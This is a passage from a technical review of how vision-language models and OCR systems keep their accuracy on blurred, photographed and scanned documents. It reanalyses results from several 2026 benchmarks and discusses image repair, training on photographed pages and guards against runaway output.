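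Retention can rise with clean accuracy along such a line even if no system is unusually robust. On the OCR1.0 line, the predicted WCR is 0.78 at 50% clean accuracy and 0.89 at 80%. On the OCR2.0 line, it rises only from 0.67 to 0.72 over the same range. The next table shows how far eight systems are from each line, in percentage points of worst-condition accuracy.

| System | OCR1.0 | OCR2.0 |
|---|---|---|
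| Gemini-3-Flash, thinking mode | +4 | +13 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +2 | +12 |
| GPT-5.1 | +4 | +4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +2 | +4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5 | +2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −2 | −2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −1 | −7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | −2 | −10 |

Gemini-3-Flash's high WCR on OCR1.0 is mostly what its clean accuracy predicts, but its result on OCR2.0 is much better than the trend predicts. These comparisons with the trend are relative only to the systems in OCR-Robust. Taori and colleagues could fit their line to models with no special treatment for robustness, but OCR-Robust has no comparable group. With only 18 systems, outliers also shift the fitted line towards them.

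### Scores close to a ceiling or a floor

Clean accuracy cannot separate models well if they all score nearly the same. In the Devanagari transcription test, for example, clean error rates were all below 4%, but error rates under blur differed greatly. Similar clean scores don't explain the OCR2.0 results, where clean accuracy varies widely, but they do affect other benchmarks.

In Saxena and colleagues' main comparison, nine models have clean accuracies between 85.3% and 90.7% on MMBench, one of the two general benchmarks in VLM-RobustBench. Each model's largest accuracy loss under any of 133 corruption settings is between 26 and 34 points. The correlation between clean accuracy and largest loss is −0.14, but a weak correlation is not surprising when the clean accuracies are all within six points of each other.

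On MMMU-Pro, the other benchmark, the same correlation is 0.80, so more accurate models tend to lose more. Qwen3-VL-4B scores 31.5% on clean images and loses at most 7.4 points, while Qwen3-VL-30B scores 40.7% and loses up to 14.5. But the 4B model has much less accuracy to lose when images are corrupted, because having the images raises its score by only 7.1 points, compared with 17.0 for the 30B model.

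*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that robustness and accuracy were also only weakly correlated in *MMRobust-Bench*, which applies 14 corruptions to seven benchmarks. The correlations within VLM-RobustBench suggest that such a result may depend heavily on which benchmarks a study includes and how much their questions depend on the image.

### Fine detail and the font test

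A model might also score well on clean images because it uses fine details that corruption destroys. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation for their font-recognition results in *Reading ≠ Seeing*. They generated 250 images of text and asked four multiple-choice questions about each image, one each on the font's family, size, style (such as bold or italic) and colour. Guessing would score 25%.

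Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate of 15 models on clean images, at 66.7%. The researchers also tested three of the models under noise, blur, JPEG compression and rotation. Gemini-3-Flash lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.1% on clean images and between 46% and 53% on corrupted ones. The researchers call this a "capability-fragility trade-off".

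Qwen3-VL-8B's small drop may reflect its low starting score. Colour accounts for a quarter of the questions, and models answered over 90% of the colour questions correctly even under severe damage. A model that recognises every colour and guesses on the other questions would score about 44%. Gemini-3-Flash starts 23 points above that level and loses 17 of them under blur, while Qwen3-VL-8B starts only seven points above it and loses about five in its worst condition. Both models therefore lose a similar share of their margin above 44%. Even under blur, Gemini-3-Flash scores 49.4%, which is within Qwen3-VL-8B's range.

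GPT-5.2 scored 53.5% on clean images and 61.8% after mild JPEG compression. Zhou, Yu and colleagues suggest that compression smooths out noise that interferes with font recognition, but they had generated the images digitally, without noise. It is more likely that the 53.5% baseline was low. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 scored 59.9% on clean images, with a 95% interval of 56.8% to 62.9%, which includes the score under compression. The researchers attribute the difference between the two clean scores to variation in the model's responses.

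The font study's resolution test has a different problem, because shrinking an image also makes its letters look smaller. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash both lost more than 12 points on images shrunk to a quarter of their original width and height. But if 48-point letters become as small as 12-point ones, a model that answers "12-point" has described the image correctly and is still marked wrong. For the size questions, resizing is therefore not a corruption in the usual sense.

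Recognising a font is a different task from reading. A reader can identify an "a" without noticing the small differences between Arial and Helvetica, and the models in the study transcribed the text almost perfectly but scored barely above chance on font style. The models' ranking on fonts doesn't hold for reading either. In OCR-Robust, which includes all three, Gemini-3-Flash keeps far more of its accuracy than Qwen3-VL-8B on both parts.

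Blur probably still hurts most when the answer depends on small differences in shape, such as between a 3 and an 8. But there is no evidence here that the models that read best depend on such details more than weaker models do. Testing that would require comparing the same models on large and small print under the same blur.

### Model size and training data

Cheng and colleagues cite InternVL3.5-14B's higher WCR than InternVL3.5-38B on both parts of OCR-Robust as evidence that scale alone does not ensure robustness. This evidence is weak. On OCR1.0, the 14B model's WCR of 0.838 is within the 38B model's interval. On OCR2.0, its WCR of 0.738 is just above the 38B model's upper limit of 0.733, but they give no interval for the 14B model, whose score is also uncertain, probably by a similar amount.

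The larger model's lower retention also makes little practical difference. In the worst condition, InternVL3.5-38B answers about 15 more questions correctly than the 14B model on OCR1.0 and three fewer on OCR2.0.

Saxena and colleagues provide some independent support for the claim about scale. They count a severe failure when a corruption removes more than a tenth of a model's clean accuracy. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B both fail severely in 3.8% of corruption settings. The InternVL3.5 models fail severely in 8.3% to 9.8%, with no steady improvement from 4B to 14B.

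Robustness often differs more between model families than within them. Strong shot noise lowers Gemma-3-12B's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1, while strong pixelation lowers the InternVL models' scores by 13.0 and the Qwen models' by 6.1. Differences in training data, vision encoders or image resizing could produce this pattern. None of these studies changes one factor while holding the others constant.

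The evidence from image classification is more direct but mixed. Taori and colleagues found that the main models above the trend had trained on much larger and more varied datasets. One model trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the trend, but another trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. Training on smaller random portions of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. The variety of the data may therefore matter more than the amount, though these experiments do not establish that.

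### Gains from reasoning

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to retention on OCR2.0, seemingly because the Qwen3-VL Thinking models have the highest clean accuracies there but WCRs of only 0.624 and 0.579. Cheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these WCRs, but the difference from Gemini-3-Flash's 0.860 is far too large to be due to chance.

Comparing each Thinking model with the ordinary model of the same size gives a different result. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 330 on OCR2.0.

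| Model | Clean | Worst condition | WCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 163 | 103 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 258 | 161 | 0.624 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 164 | 91 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 254 | 147 | 0.579 |

Thinking adds at least 90 correct answers on clean images but hardly changes retention. We would expect this if the Thinking models are better at working out an answer but no better at reading a damaged chart. The step-by-step prompts discussed earlier had a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that internalised reasoning is more vulnerable on structured content, but the ordinary models are just as vulnerable.

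On OCR1.0, the Thinking models do retain more. WCR is 0.875 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 0.770 for the ordinary 8B model, and the difference is probably not due to chance. This is possibly because OCR1.0 includes mathematics problems that a model can solve from the question text alone, so better reasoning adds correct answers that image damage can't affect.

Gemini-3-Flash scores nearly the same with and without thinking mode, so better reasoning doesn't explain its high retention either. Its advantage on damaged charts more likely comes from how it reads images, but Google has not published enough about the model to identify the cause.

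If clean accuracy reflects both reading and reasoning, it should predict retention best among systems that reason in similar ways. Leaving out the two Thinking models and the PaddleOCR pipeline with GPT-5.1, whose transcripts omit much of what a chart shows, raises the OCR2.0 correlation to 0.70. This is suggestive, but the exclusions were chosen after the results were known, and the correlation falls to 0.37 when Gemini-3-Flash's two end-to-end entries are also removed.

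### Results for newer models

The systems in OCR-Robust's main comparison date from spring 2025 to January 2026, and the closed models among them already have successors. Cheng and colleagues tested one later model, GPT-5.4, on OCR1.0. It had an RCR of 0.917 and a CRI of 0.840, while GPT-5.2 had an RCR of 0.911 and a CRI of 0.816.

They don't give GPT-5.4's clean accuracy or WCR, but the formula for CRI makes it possible to calculate its accuracy in the worst condition:

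*A* × WCR = CRI³ / RCR = 0.840³ / 0.917 ≈ 0.65

GPT-5.4 therefore answers about 65% of the questions correctly in its worst condition, five points more than GPT-5.2, although the two models' average retention is nearly the same. Its CRI is still below that of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Adding one to three worked examples to the prompt moved GPT-5.4's CRI to between 0.838 and 0.853, so a difference of about 0.01 between two models could come from the prompt alone.

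## Whether controlled tests match photographed and scanned documents

Each corruption in OCR-Robust isolates a single cause of error on an otherwise identical page. Real damage, such as that in photographed receipts, is less orderly, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim that OCR-Robust reproduces it. A controlled test helps people who photograph receipts only if its results also hold for real photographs.

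### What a photograph adds

A phone turns a page into an image file in roughly this order:

photo = compress(process(blur(light × warp(page)) + noise))

When someone photographs a document with a phone, the curve of the page and the camera angle distort its shape, and shadows or a flash make the lighting uneven. The lens and any movement then blur the image, and the sensor adds noise. Finally, the phone's software reduces the noise, sharpens the edges and compresses the file.

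OCR-Robust applies one defect at a time to a finished image, so it doesn't test how the steps in capturing and processing an image affect each other. For instance, noise reduction can erase a thin stroke that blur has weakened, and sharpening can put pale halos around letters that compression then distorts.

A tilted camera also makes the severity of the damage vary within a single photograph. Suppose the far edge of a page is 60 centimetres from the phone and the near edge is 40. Letters at the far edge appear two thirds as wide as those at the near edge and, because the tilt also foreshortens them, only 44% as tall. If capitals are 24 pixels high at the near edge, they are about 11 at the far edge, where the same blur does more harm because the letters are smaller.

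### The same pages, simulated and recaptured

PureDocBench, the benchmark in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), makes it possible to compare simulated damage with real damage on the same pages. It tests document parsing, which means transcribing a whole page with its formulas and tables. Language models wrote the 1,475 pages as web code, in ten domains such as finance, medicine and law. The correct transcription comes from that code and applies to all three versions of a page:

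- **Clean:** the page as a web browser displays it.
- **Digital:** the clean image after software has applied one of ten combinations of defects, such as those of an aged archive page, a fax or a bound book. Each combination covers 147 or 148 pages, at moderate strength.
- **Real:** a phone photograph of a print, a photocopy or a screen, or a screenshot that has been through social-media compression. The photographs include creased paper, low light, flash, shadows and oblique angles.

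The score for each version, out of 100, is the average of three parts:

score = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score] / 3

The table shows nine of the 58 systems tested, with retention relative to the Clean score.

| System | Clean | Digital | Real | Digital retention | Real retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
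| Claude Opus 5 | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| DotsMOCR | 76.27 | 73.16 | 61.73 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.15 | 71.73 | 61.59 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.44 | 72.03 | 62.73 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.04 | 69.28 | 71.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Dolphin-v2 | 65.90 | 60.24 | 44.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

DotsMOCR, a specialised document parser, keeps 96% of its clean score on the simulated (Digital) pages but only 81% on the recaptured (Real) ones. Across all 58 systems, the average loss is 3.34 points on Digital pages and 11.61 on Real pages, more than three times as much.

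The simulation ran at one moderate setting, and a stronger one might have produced the same average loss, so this doesn't prove that simulated damage is inherently too mild.

Some Real images were also too damaged for a fair test. Two people checked the pages most at risk and found 83 Real images, 5.6% of the total, whose text they could not reliably read. Most were photographs of very long pages, which must shrink a lot to fit in one frame. Excluding these images raised the Real score by an average of 2.32 points across the 51 systems in that check, so unreadable text may account for up to a fifth of the average loss on Real. DotsMOCR's retention rises from 0.81 to about 0.85 without them, although its clean score still includes those pages.

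The scores also give partial credit, so retention here is not comparable with retention in OCR-Robust. On one compressed screenshot, a system misread a subscription price range of $99–499 as $39–99, an error that barely affects the score for a full page.

### Whether the simulation predicts the ranking

Ranking the 58 systems by their Digital scores gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their Real scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The rank correlation between Clean and Real scores is 0.91, so the simulation predicts the Real order only slightly better than a clean test does.

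As in OCR-Robust, these correlations are high partly because the systems vary widely in quality, with Clean scores ranging from 33 to 87. Someone choosing a system would compare only the best ones, and among the 20 with the highest Digital scores, the correlation between Digital and Real is 0.78. TeleOCR ranks second on Digital but eighth on Real, while Claude Opus 5 ranks 13th on Digital and second on Real.

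Retention is harder to predict than the score. The rank correlation between Digital and Real retention is 0.69, or 0.75 without Claude Opus 5. For example, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 both keep 97% of their clean score on the Digital pages, but on the Real pages Kimi K2.6 keeps 94% and MiniMax-M3 only 76%.

Two results in the table are hard to explain as effects of image quality. Gemini-3.1-Pro scores higher on the Real pages than on the Clean ones, although recapturing a page cannot make it easier to read. Its table score on academic pages rises from 77.9 on Clean to 92.7 on Real, possibly because some of its output on clean pages was incomplete or badly formatted. Claude Opus 5's text error nearly doubles from Clean to Digital (0.191 to 0.351) but is lower than that on Real (0.294). *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* does not explain either result. Small differences in retention mean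 little if such anomalies can move a score by several points.

The type of system has a more consistent effect. General VLMs lose an average of 9.30 points on Real, compared with 12.99 for specialised models that transcribe a page in one pass and 14.23 for parsers that first detect the layout and then read each region. Errors in layout detection may lower the parsers' scores substantially, because they never read a region they fail to detect.

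Recapturing a page does not seem to lower table scores more than text scores. The three systems with the best Real scores, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, keep 91% to 94% of their table scores and 87% to 92% of their text scores. In OCR-Robust, worst-case retention was much lower on charts, tables and geometry than on text. The two tests measure different things, since a parser gets credit for a table's structure even if some of the digits are wrong, and a result from one is a poor guide to the other.

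### Five ways to recapture a page

PureDocBench's Real track mixes many kinds of damage, so its scores don't show which kind matters most. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, separated them. They took the 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench v1.5, a widely used parsing benchmark, and captured every page in five ways, for a total of 6,775 images:

- scans, including slanted, stapled and low-quality ones;
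- photographs of folded, rolled, crumpled or curved paper (warping);
- photographs of the page on a screen;
- photographs in poor or uneven light;
- photographs from an angle (skew).

The documents were printed and scanned at 1,200 dots per inch and photographed with Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO phones. The scoring formula is the same as PureDocBench's. There are no scores for the digital originals, so the last column compares skew with scanning, the easiest condition for most systems.

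| System | Scan | Warping | Screen | Light | Skew | Skew / scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 92.48 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 | 0.98 |
| GLM-OCR | 92.67 | 90.68 | 91.75 | 91.12 | 85.39 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.59 | 66.53 | 71.65 | 76.02 | 61.28 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.47 | 88.90 | 88.86 | 89.53 | 89.45 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.43 | 89.99 | 89.27 | 89.27 | 86.56 | 0.97 |
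| PP-StructureV3 | 84.68 | 59.34 | 66.89 | 73.38 | 37.98 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.43 | 76.26 | 76.75 | 80.88 | 75.00 | 0.89 |

The 20 systems in the comparison average 87.9 on scans, 85.2 in poor light, 83.4 on screens, 81.3 on warped paper and 76.1 on skewed photographs. Changes to the page's shape therefore do more harm than changes to its lighting. OCR-Robust includes neither uneven light nor a tilted camera, and leaving out the tilted camera looks more serious.

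Leaving out camera angle matters much more when a test includes OCR pipelines than when it compares only general VLMs. DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini-3 Pro score about the same on scans but 28 points apart on skewed photographs. PP-StructureV3, a conventional pipeline, loses more than half of its score on skewed photographs. Cui and colleagues attribute such losses to layout rules designed for straight, level lines. Of the six general VLMs they tested, five lose less than three points, if any, between scans and skewed photographs, while GPT-5.2 loses nine.

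The results also show that a model can do badly in the worst condition of a synthetic test and still read photographs well. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scores 93.43 on scans and 91.66 on skewed photographs. It is also the transcription model in OCR-Robust's two pipelines, which lost 20% to 34% of their accuracy in their worst condition. Part of the difference arises because OCR-Robust scores answers instead of transcriptions. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 may also have trained on photographs of documents but not on pages with displaced colour channels.

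The study by Cui and colleagues probably understates the losses, partly because it replaced unusable images of the kind real users would produce. A group of VLMs flagged images on which every model failed badly, and people then retook the unusable ones. PureDocBench's main scores, by contrast, include the 83 unreadable images.

The choice of pages also affects scores. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which comes from the same Baidu team as the benchmark, leads it with an average of 93.19, but scores 54.24 on PureDocBench's Real pages and ranks 39th of 58. It scores only 64.46 on PureDocBench's Clean pages, so for this model, changing the documents mattered far more than photographing them. Developers have had time to tune their models to OmniDocBench's public pages, while PureDocBench's are newly written.

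### Questions about photographed pages

WildDoc, which Wang, Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests question answering instead of transcription. Each question has four photographs taken under different conditions. The table shows results from 2026, including those in *DocIntent*. Consistency is measured across all four photographs.

| Model | Average score | Consistency | Questions that depend on the photograph |
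|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.0 | 75.5 | at least 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.5 | 49.7 | at least 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5 | 30.5 | at least 36% |

The last column follows from the other two if every answer counts as simply right or wrong. The gap between the average and the consistency comes from questions that a model answers correctly on one, two or three of the photographs. Each of these adds at most three quarters of a question to the average, so their share is at least

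(average − consistency) / 0.75

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that is (57.5 − 30.5) / 0.75 = 36%. On these questions, at least one of the four photographs contained enough information for a correct answer, so taking another picture would often help.

Image size may explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score. The model is in Claude's standard tier, which accepts smaller images than Claude Opus 5 does. If an A4 page fills 80% of the height of a phone photograph, its 12-point characters would be about 9 or 10 pixels high in that tier, before any blur. Claude Opus 5 has the second-best Real score in PureDocBench, so the WildDoc result probably doesn't apply to newer Claude models.

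In the original version of *CC-OCR v2*, a benchmark of business documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0 on question answering and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.5. The gap is half a point, compared with 25 points on WildDoc. The two benchmarks use different questions, but the results suggest that photographs reveal a difference between these models that tests on ordinary document collections don't.

### Naturally poor images

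Images in real archives and offices are already damaged to different degrees, so testers can also sort them by quality. In *CC-OCR v2*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) labelled 7,093 samples by image quality, lighting, capture method and seven other properties. They report that most of the six leading models they analysed do worse on blurred and low-resolution images than on clear ones. Scores vary much less between photographs, scans and screenshots. This fits the idea that performance depends on how much detail an image preserves rather than on whether it is a photograph.

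The comparison is weaker than one between versions of the same page, because blurred images may include more handwriting or receipts, which are hard to read even without blur. Clear images also make up 91.5% of the benchmark, leaving only about 600 that are not clear.

The way Xu and colleagues selected samples could hide some of the effect of blur. They discarded samples that several small models consistently solved, so the clear images that remained were difficult for other reasons, such as a complicated layout. This lowers the scores on clear images and narrows the gap between clear and blurred ones.

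Singh's Devanagari study also includes 300 real scans, but each contains only a single word or a short phrase. On texts this short, one wrong character raises CER sharply. In an eight-character word, for example, it gives a CER of 12.5%, which equals GPT-5.5's median. The scans also have no columns or tables, so they don't test whether a model can find the right line on a full page.

The scans do show that runaway transcriptions can occur without artificial blur. Mistral OCR's mean CER was 90.7%, although its CER was above 50% on only 24 scans. Even if every other scan had a CER of 50%, those 24 would need to average about 560% to produce that mean, so the outputs for them were, on average, more than five times as long as the true text.

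### Which conclusions carry over

A controlled test can distinguish systems that do well on real captures from those that do poorly, but so can a test on clean images. Controlled tests are much less reliable for ranking systems with similar scores. Anyone choosing between two leading models needs results on photographs, preferably of their own kind of document.

The amount of accuracy lost in controlled tests does not carry over to photographed and scanned documents. PureDocBench's simulation underestimated the average loss from recapture by a factor of more than three, while OCR-Robust's worst conditions probably overstate the risk for systems like PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. A WCR of 0.80 therefore does not mean that a model will lose a fifth of its correct answers on users' photographs.

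Findings about one kind of image corruption apply only to that kind. A model that loses accuracy under motion blur will probably also misread blurred photographs, especially where the print is small. But good results under blur, snow and color shift are little evidence of how well a model will read a tilted page.

Of the OCR-Robust findings, the high retention of Google's Gemini models has the most support from real captures. Gemini-3 Pro's score barely drops in Real5-OmniDocBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash has the best Real score in PureDocBench, and Gemini-3.1-Pro is both accurate and fairly consistent on WildDoc. Cheng and colleagues tested a different version, Gemini-3-Flash, so these results support the robustness of the Gemini family more than that model's exact score.

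None of these studies tests OCR-Robust's predictions directly. Only two of OCR-Robust's 18 systems, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B, appear in PureDocBench, which tests transcription. A direct test would involve printing the images behind OCR-Robust's 812 questions, photographing the prints and asking the same models the same questions. Comparing each model's retention on the photographs with its published RCR and WCR would show whether either score predicts performance on photographed documents.

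## What reduces the loss

There are three ways to limit the harm from a damaged page: repair the image, train the model to read such pages, or let the model decline to answer when it can't read what it needs.

### Repairing the image for one question

*DocIntent* (August 2026) describes a system that needs no training and repairs a photographed document only as far as the question requires. The VLM that answers the question also decides what to repair, and separate restoration programs make the repairs.

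1. The model looks at the image and the question and judges whether it can answer. If so, it answers at once, even if other parts of the page are damaged.
2. If not, it names the damage that most hinders the answer and picks a tool for it. The tools reduce blur, flatten a warped page, remove shadows, even out the lighting, remove moiré (the ripples in photographs of screens) and rotate the page by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
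3. The tool produces a new image.
4. The model compares the images before and after the repair. If the text it needs has become easier to read, it keeps the new image. If not, it goes back to the old one and stops using that tool.
5. The process returns to the first step. It ends when the model can answer or has no suitable tool left, or after ten rounds.

In one example, removing a shadow made the text harder to read, so the system undid the change. It then tried evening out the lighting, which worked.

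The table compares this method with others on WildDoc, where consistency again covers all four photographs for each question.

| Method | Gemini-3.1-Pro average | Gemini-3.1-Pro consistency | Qwen3.5-9B average | Qwen3.5-9B consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83.0 | 75.5 | 68.5 | 49.7 |
| Every tool in a fixed order | 79.5 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 47.6 |
| Tools for all damage the model identifies | 83.1 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 50.7 |
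| Human experts, without the question | 84.0 | 79.7 | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Human experts, with the question | 84.5 | 80.4 | 72.2 | 57.1 |
| DocIntent | 84.3 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 55.6 |

The consistency scores mostly differ by multiples of 0.4 points, which implies about 250 questions in each of WildDoc's three parts. If so, Gemini-3.1-Pro answered about 34 more questions correctly on all four photographs, and Qwen3.5-9B about 44 more. Repeating the test changed consistency by much less than that.

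Applying every tool except the three rotations made both models worse. The comparison with the other methods is slightly unfair because they could use the rotations. Turning a page upright loses no detail, and *DocIntent* doesn't report how much of its gain comes from rotation alone.

The 40 experts were graduate students with experience in document restoration. When they could see the question, they used an average of 1.55 tools per image instead of 2.35, but the models' scores rose by less than one point. Experts who never saw the question did about as well as DocIntent. This suggests that choosing suitable tools matters more than attention to the question, which the paper presents as the key to successful repair.

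Undoing bad repairs also matters, especially for the weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its consistency was 50.5 without the comparison step, so that step accounts for 5.1 of the 5.9 points the model gained. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the step accounts for 1.6 of the 4.5 points gained.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gained more, with consistency rising from 30.5 to 41.7 and from 38.7 to 47.7, respectively. Flattening tools typically crop out the background around the page, which may have helped Claude by leaving the letters larger after resizing. Both models with repair still score well below Gemini-3.1-Pro without it, so their users would gain more from switching to Gemini than from repairing their images.

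Repair also raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's average token use per question from 2,376 to 6,106 and GPT-5.2's from 2,407 to 19,202. At the prices *DocIntent* gives, that is about 4 cents per question for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 6 cents for GPT-5.2. On clean pages from DocVQA, the system lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's score by 0.2 points and Qwen3.5-9B's by 0.6.

### How a repair can damage text

Developers usually train restoration tools to make the whole image resemble a clean original. One common measure of success is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between the restored pixels and the true ones:

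PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A restoration tool can get an excellent score and still change an amount. Suppose it restores the scanned supermarket receipt perfectly, except that it blackens 30 white pixels beside the 3 in the yoghurt's price, so that 2.35 becomes 2.85. The receipt has about 2.7 million pixels, so the MSE is only 0.000011 and the PSNR is about 50 decibels, which indicates a nearly perfect copy.

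A deblurring program is more likely to change characters when the blur is strong, because several different originals could have produced nearly the same blurred image. The program tends to produce shapes that were common in its training data. If it turns a smudged 3 into a sharp 8, the VLM no longer has any sign that the digit was unclear.

Comparing the images before and after processing would catch letters that the tool has smeared or bent. It is less likely to catch a sharp but wrong digit, because the model compares how easy the two versions are to read and has no access to the true price. Keeping the original photograph and checking important amounts against it would reduce this risk.

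### Whether models can judge image quality

A system that repairs images must first recognise the damage. *Q-Doc* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in six models from 2024, using 4,260 phone photographs of 30 documents, with poor light, motion blur, defocus or a combination of these. The models had to rate each image, name the damage and judge its severity.

GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.45 for the best model, DeepSeek-VL2. When each photograph had at most one kind of damage, GPT-4o named it correctly 38% of the time. Always answering "defocus" would have scored 36%, because 240 of the 660 photographs were out of focus.

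GPT-4o did better at judging severity. Given the kind of damage and three levels to choose from, it was right for 69% of images with one kind of damage and 48% of images with several.

Huang, Wu and colleagues also tried what they call chain-of-thought prompting with DeepSeek-VL2. For the overall rating, the prompt told the model to consider whether the text was sharp and the light even, but allowed only a one-word reply, so it worked more like a checklist than written reasoning. On images with several kinds of damage, the share of exactly correct descriptions rose from 25% to 36%. The paper reports improvement at every level, but accuracy in judging the severity of single kinds of damage fell from 35.1% to 34.7%.

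The models in Q-Doc are old, but the WildDoc results suggest that newer ones have a similar weakness. When Gemini-3.1-Pro listed all the damage it saw and applied a tool for each kind, its scores hardly changed. Judging whether a particular price is legible may be easier than describing everything wrong with a photograph.

### Training on photographed pages

Training can reduce the loss without adding steps when the model is used. The clearest recent example is OvisOCR3, a small transcription model from Alibaba with 0.8 billion parameters. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its predecessor on PureDocBench, which has clean, digitally damaged and recaptured versions of the same pages.

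| Model | Clean | Digital | Real | Loss from Clean to Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvisOCR2 | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 | 15.04 |
| OvisOCR3 | 85.89 | 82.98 | 78.05 | 7.84 |

The new model scored 4.4 points higher on clean pages and 11.6 points higher on recaptured ones, so it improved at handling recapture as well as at reading in general. Retention on the recaptured pages rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

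OvisOCR3's training had four stages:

- **Broad training** on about 72 million examples, including photographed and degraded documents.
- **Balanced training** on 8.8 million examples, spread more evenly over five kinds of task. These included difficult cases such as photographed pages in many languages.
- **Distillation**, in which the model writes its own transcription and learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to each next token. There was one teacher for each kind of task.
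- **Reinforcement learning**, which rewards accurate output. For document parsing, the reward combines scores for text, tables and formulas.

The photographed pages are a plausible cause of the improvement, but the amount of training data, the teachers and the rewards could also have contributed. The report doesn't isolate the effect of the photographed pages, which would require training the same model without them and testing both versions. Xia, Li and colleagues compare two ways of distilling and two ways of weighting long and short answers, but they don't report how either choice affects performance on damaged pages.

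OvisOCR2 had already gone through supervised training, reinforcement learning, distillation and the merging of several trained models, according to *技术路线新突破* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. These general methods alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two versions.

The improvement also appears on two other benchmarks. On MDPBench, which covers 17 language categories, the gap between digital and photographed documents fell from 19.6 points to 5.6. Part of that drop is probably due to better reading of non-Latin scripts, where OvisOCR2 was weak. Scores on Real5-OmniDocBench, which has five captures of every page, are easier to interpret. The table also includes three generations of Baidu's PaddleOCR-VL, with scores from *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026).

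| Model | Scan | Warping | Screen | Light | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.11 | 85.97 | 82.54 | 89.61 | 77.47 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 93.43 | 91.25 | 91.76 | 92.16 | 91.66 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 92.48 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 |
| OvisOCR2 | 93.77 | 91.40 | 93.09 | 92.88 | 90.33 |
| OvisOCR3 | 93.76 | 93.20 | 93.62 | 94.10 | 93.47 |

OvisOCR3 is no better than OvisOCR2 on scans but scores three points higher on skewed photographs, which is consistent with better handling of camera angles.

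PaddleOCR-VL improved more between its first version and version 1.5, by 14 points on skewed photographs but only one on scans. According to vLLM's guide to *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5*, the architecture is unchanged, but the model can now outline regions as polygons. This new ability could explain much of the 14-point gain. On a photograph tilted by three degrees, a line of text 1,000 pixels long rises by 52 pixels from one end to the other. An upright rectangle around that line also includes parts of the lines above and below it, while a polygon can follow the slope.

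Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced the model *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* and the benchmark Real5-OmniDocBench in the same paper. They may have trained the model for the same five kinds of capture that the benchmark tests. If so, the model's benchmark results would overstate the gain on other kinds of damage.

Version 1.6 improved by 1.0 to 1.3 points in every condition, including scans, so it seems to read better in general without being much more robust. According to PaddlePaddle's model card for *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6*, the developers found regions that the previous model read badly, added training data for them and made the reference labels more reliable. They then continued training in stages, ending with reinforcement learning. The family has since reached version 1.8 (PaddlePaddle, *PaddleOCR-VL-1.8*).

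Scores from different test runs may not be directly comparable. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 64.46 on PureDocBench's Clean pages in the results discussed earlier, but 70.52 when Xia and colleagues ran it. Its loss from Clean to Real barely changed (10.2 points and 9.7). So although OvisOCR's scores come from separate runs, the fall in its loss is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

### Guarding against runaway output

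Some errors can be fixed by limiting what the model can write, without improving how well it reads. A no-repeat guard stops the model from writing a sequence of tokens that has already appeared. Before choosing each token, the program checks the last few tokens and sets the probability of any next token that would repeat an earlier sequence to zero. This breaks the repetition loops described earlier.

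The guard limits the damage to the average error. If an output is at least as long as the true text, the edits needed to correct it can't exceed its own length. Its CER is therefore at most

CER ≤ length of output / length of true text

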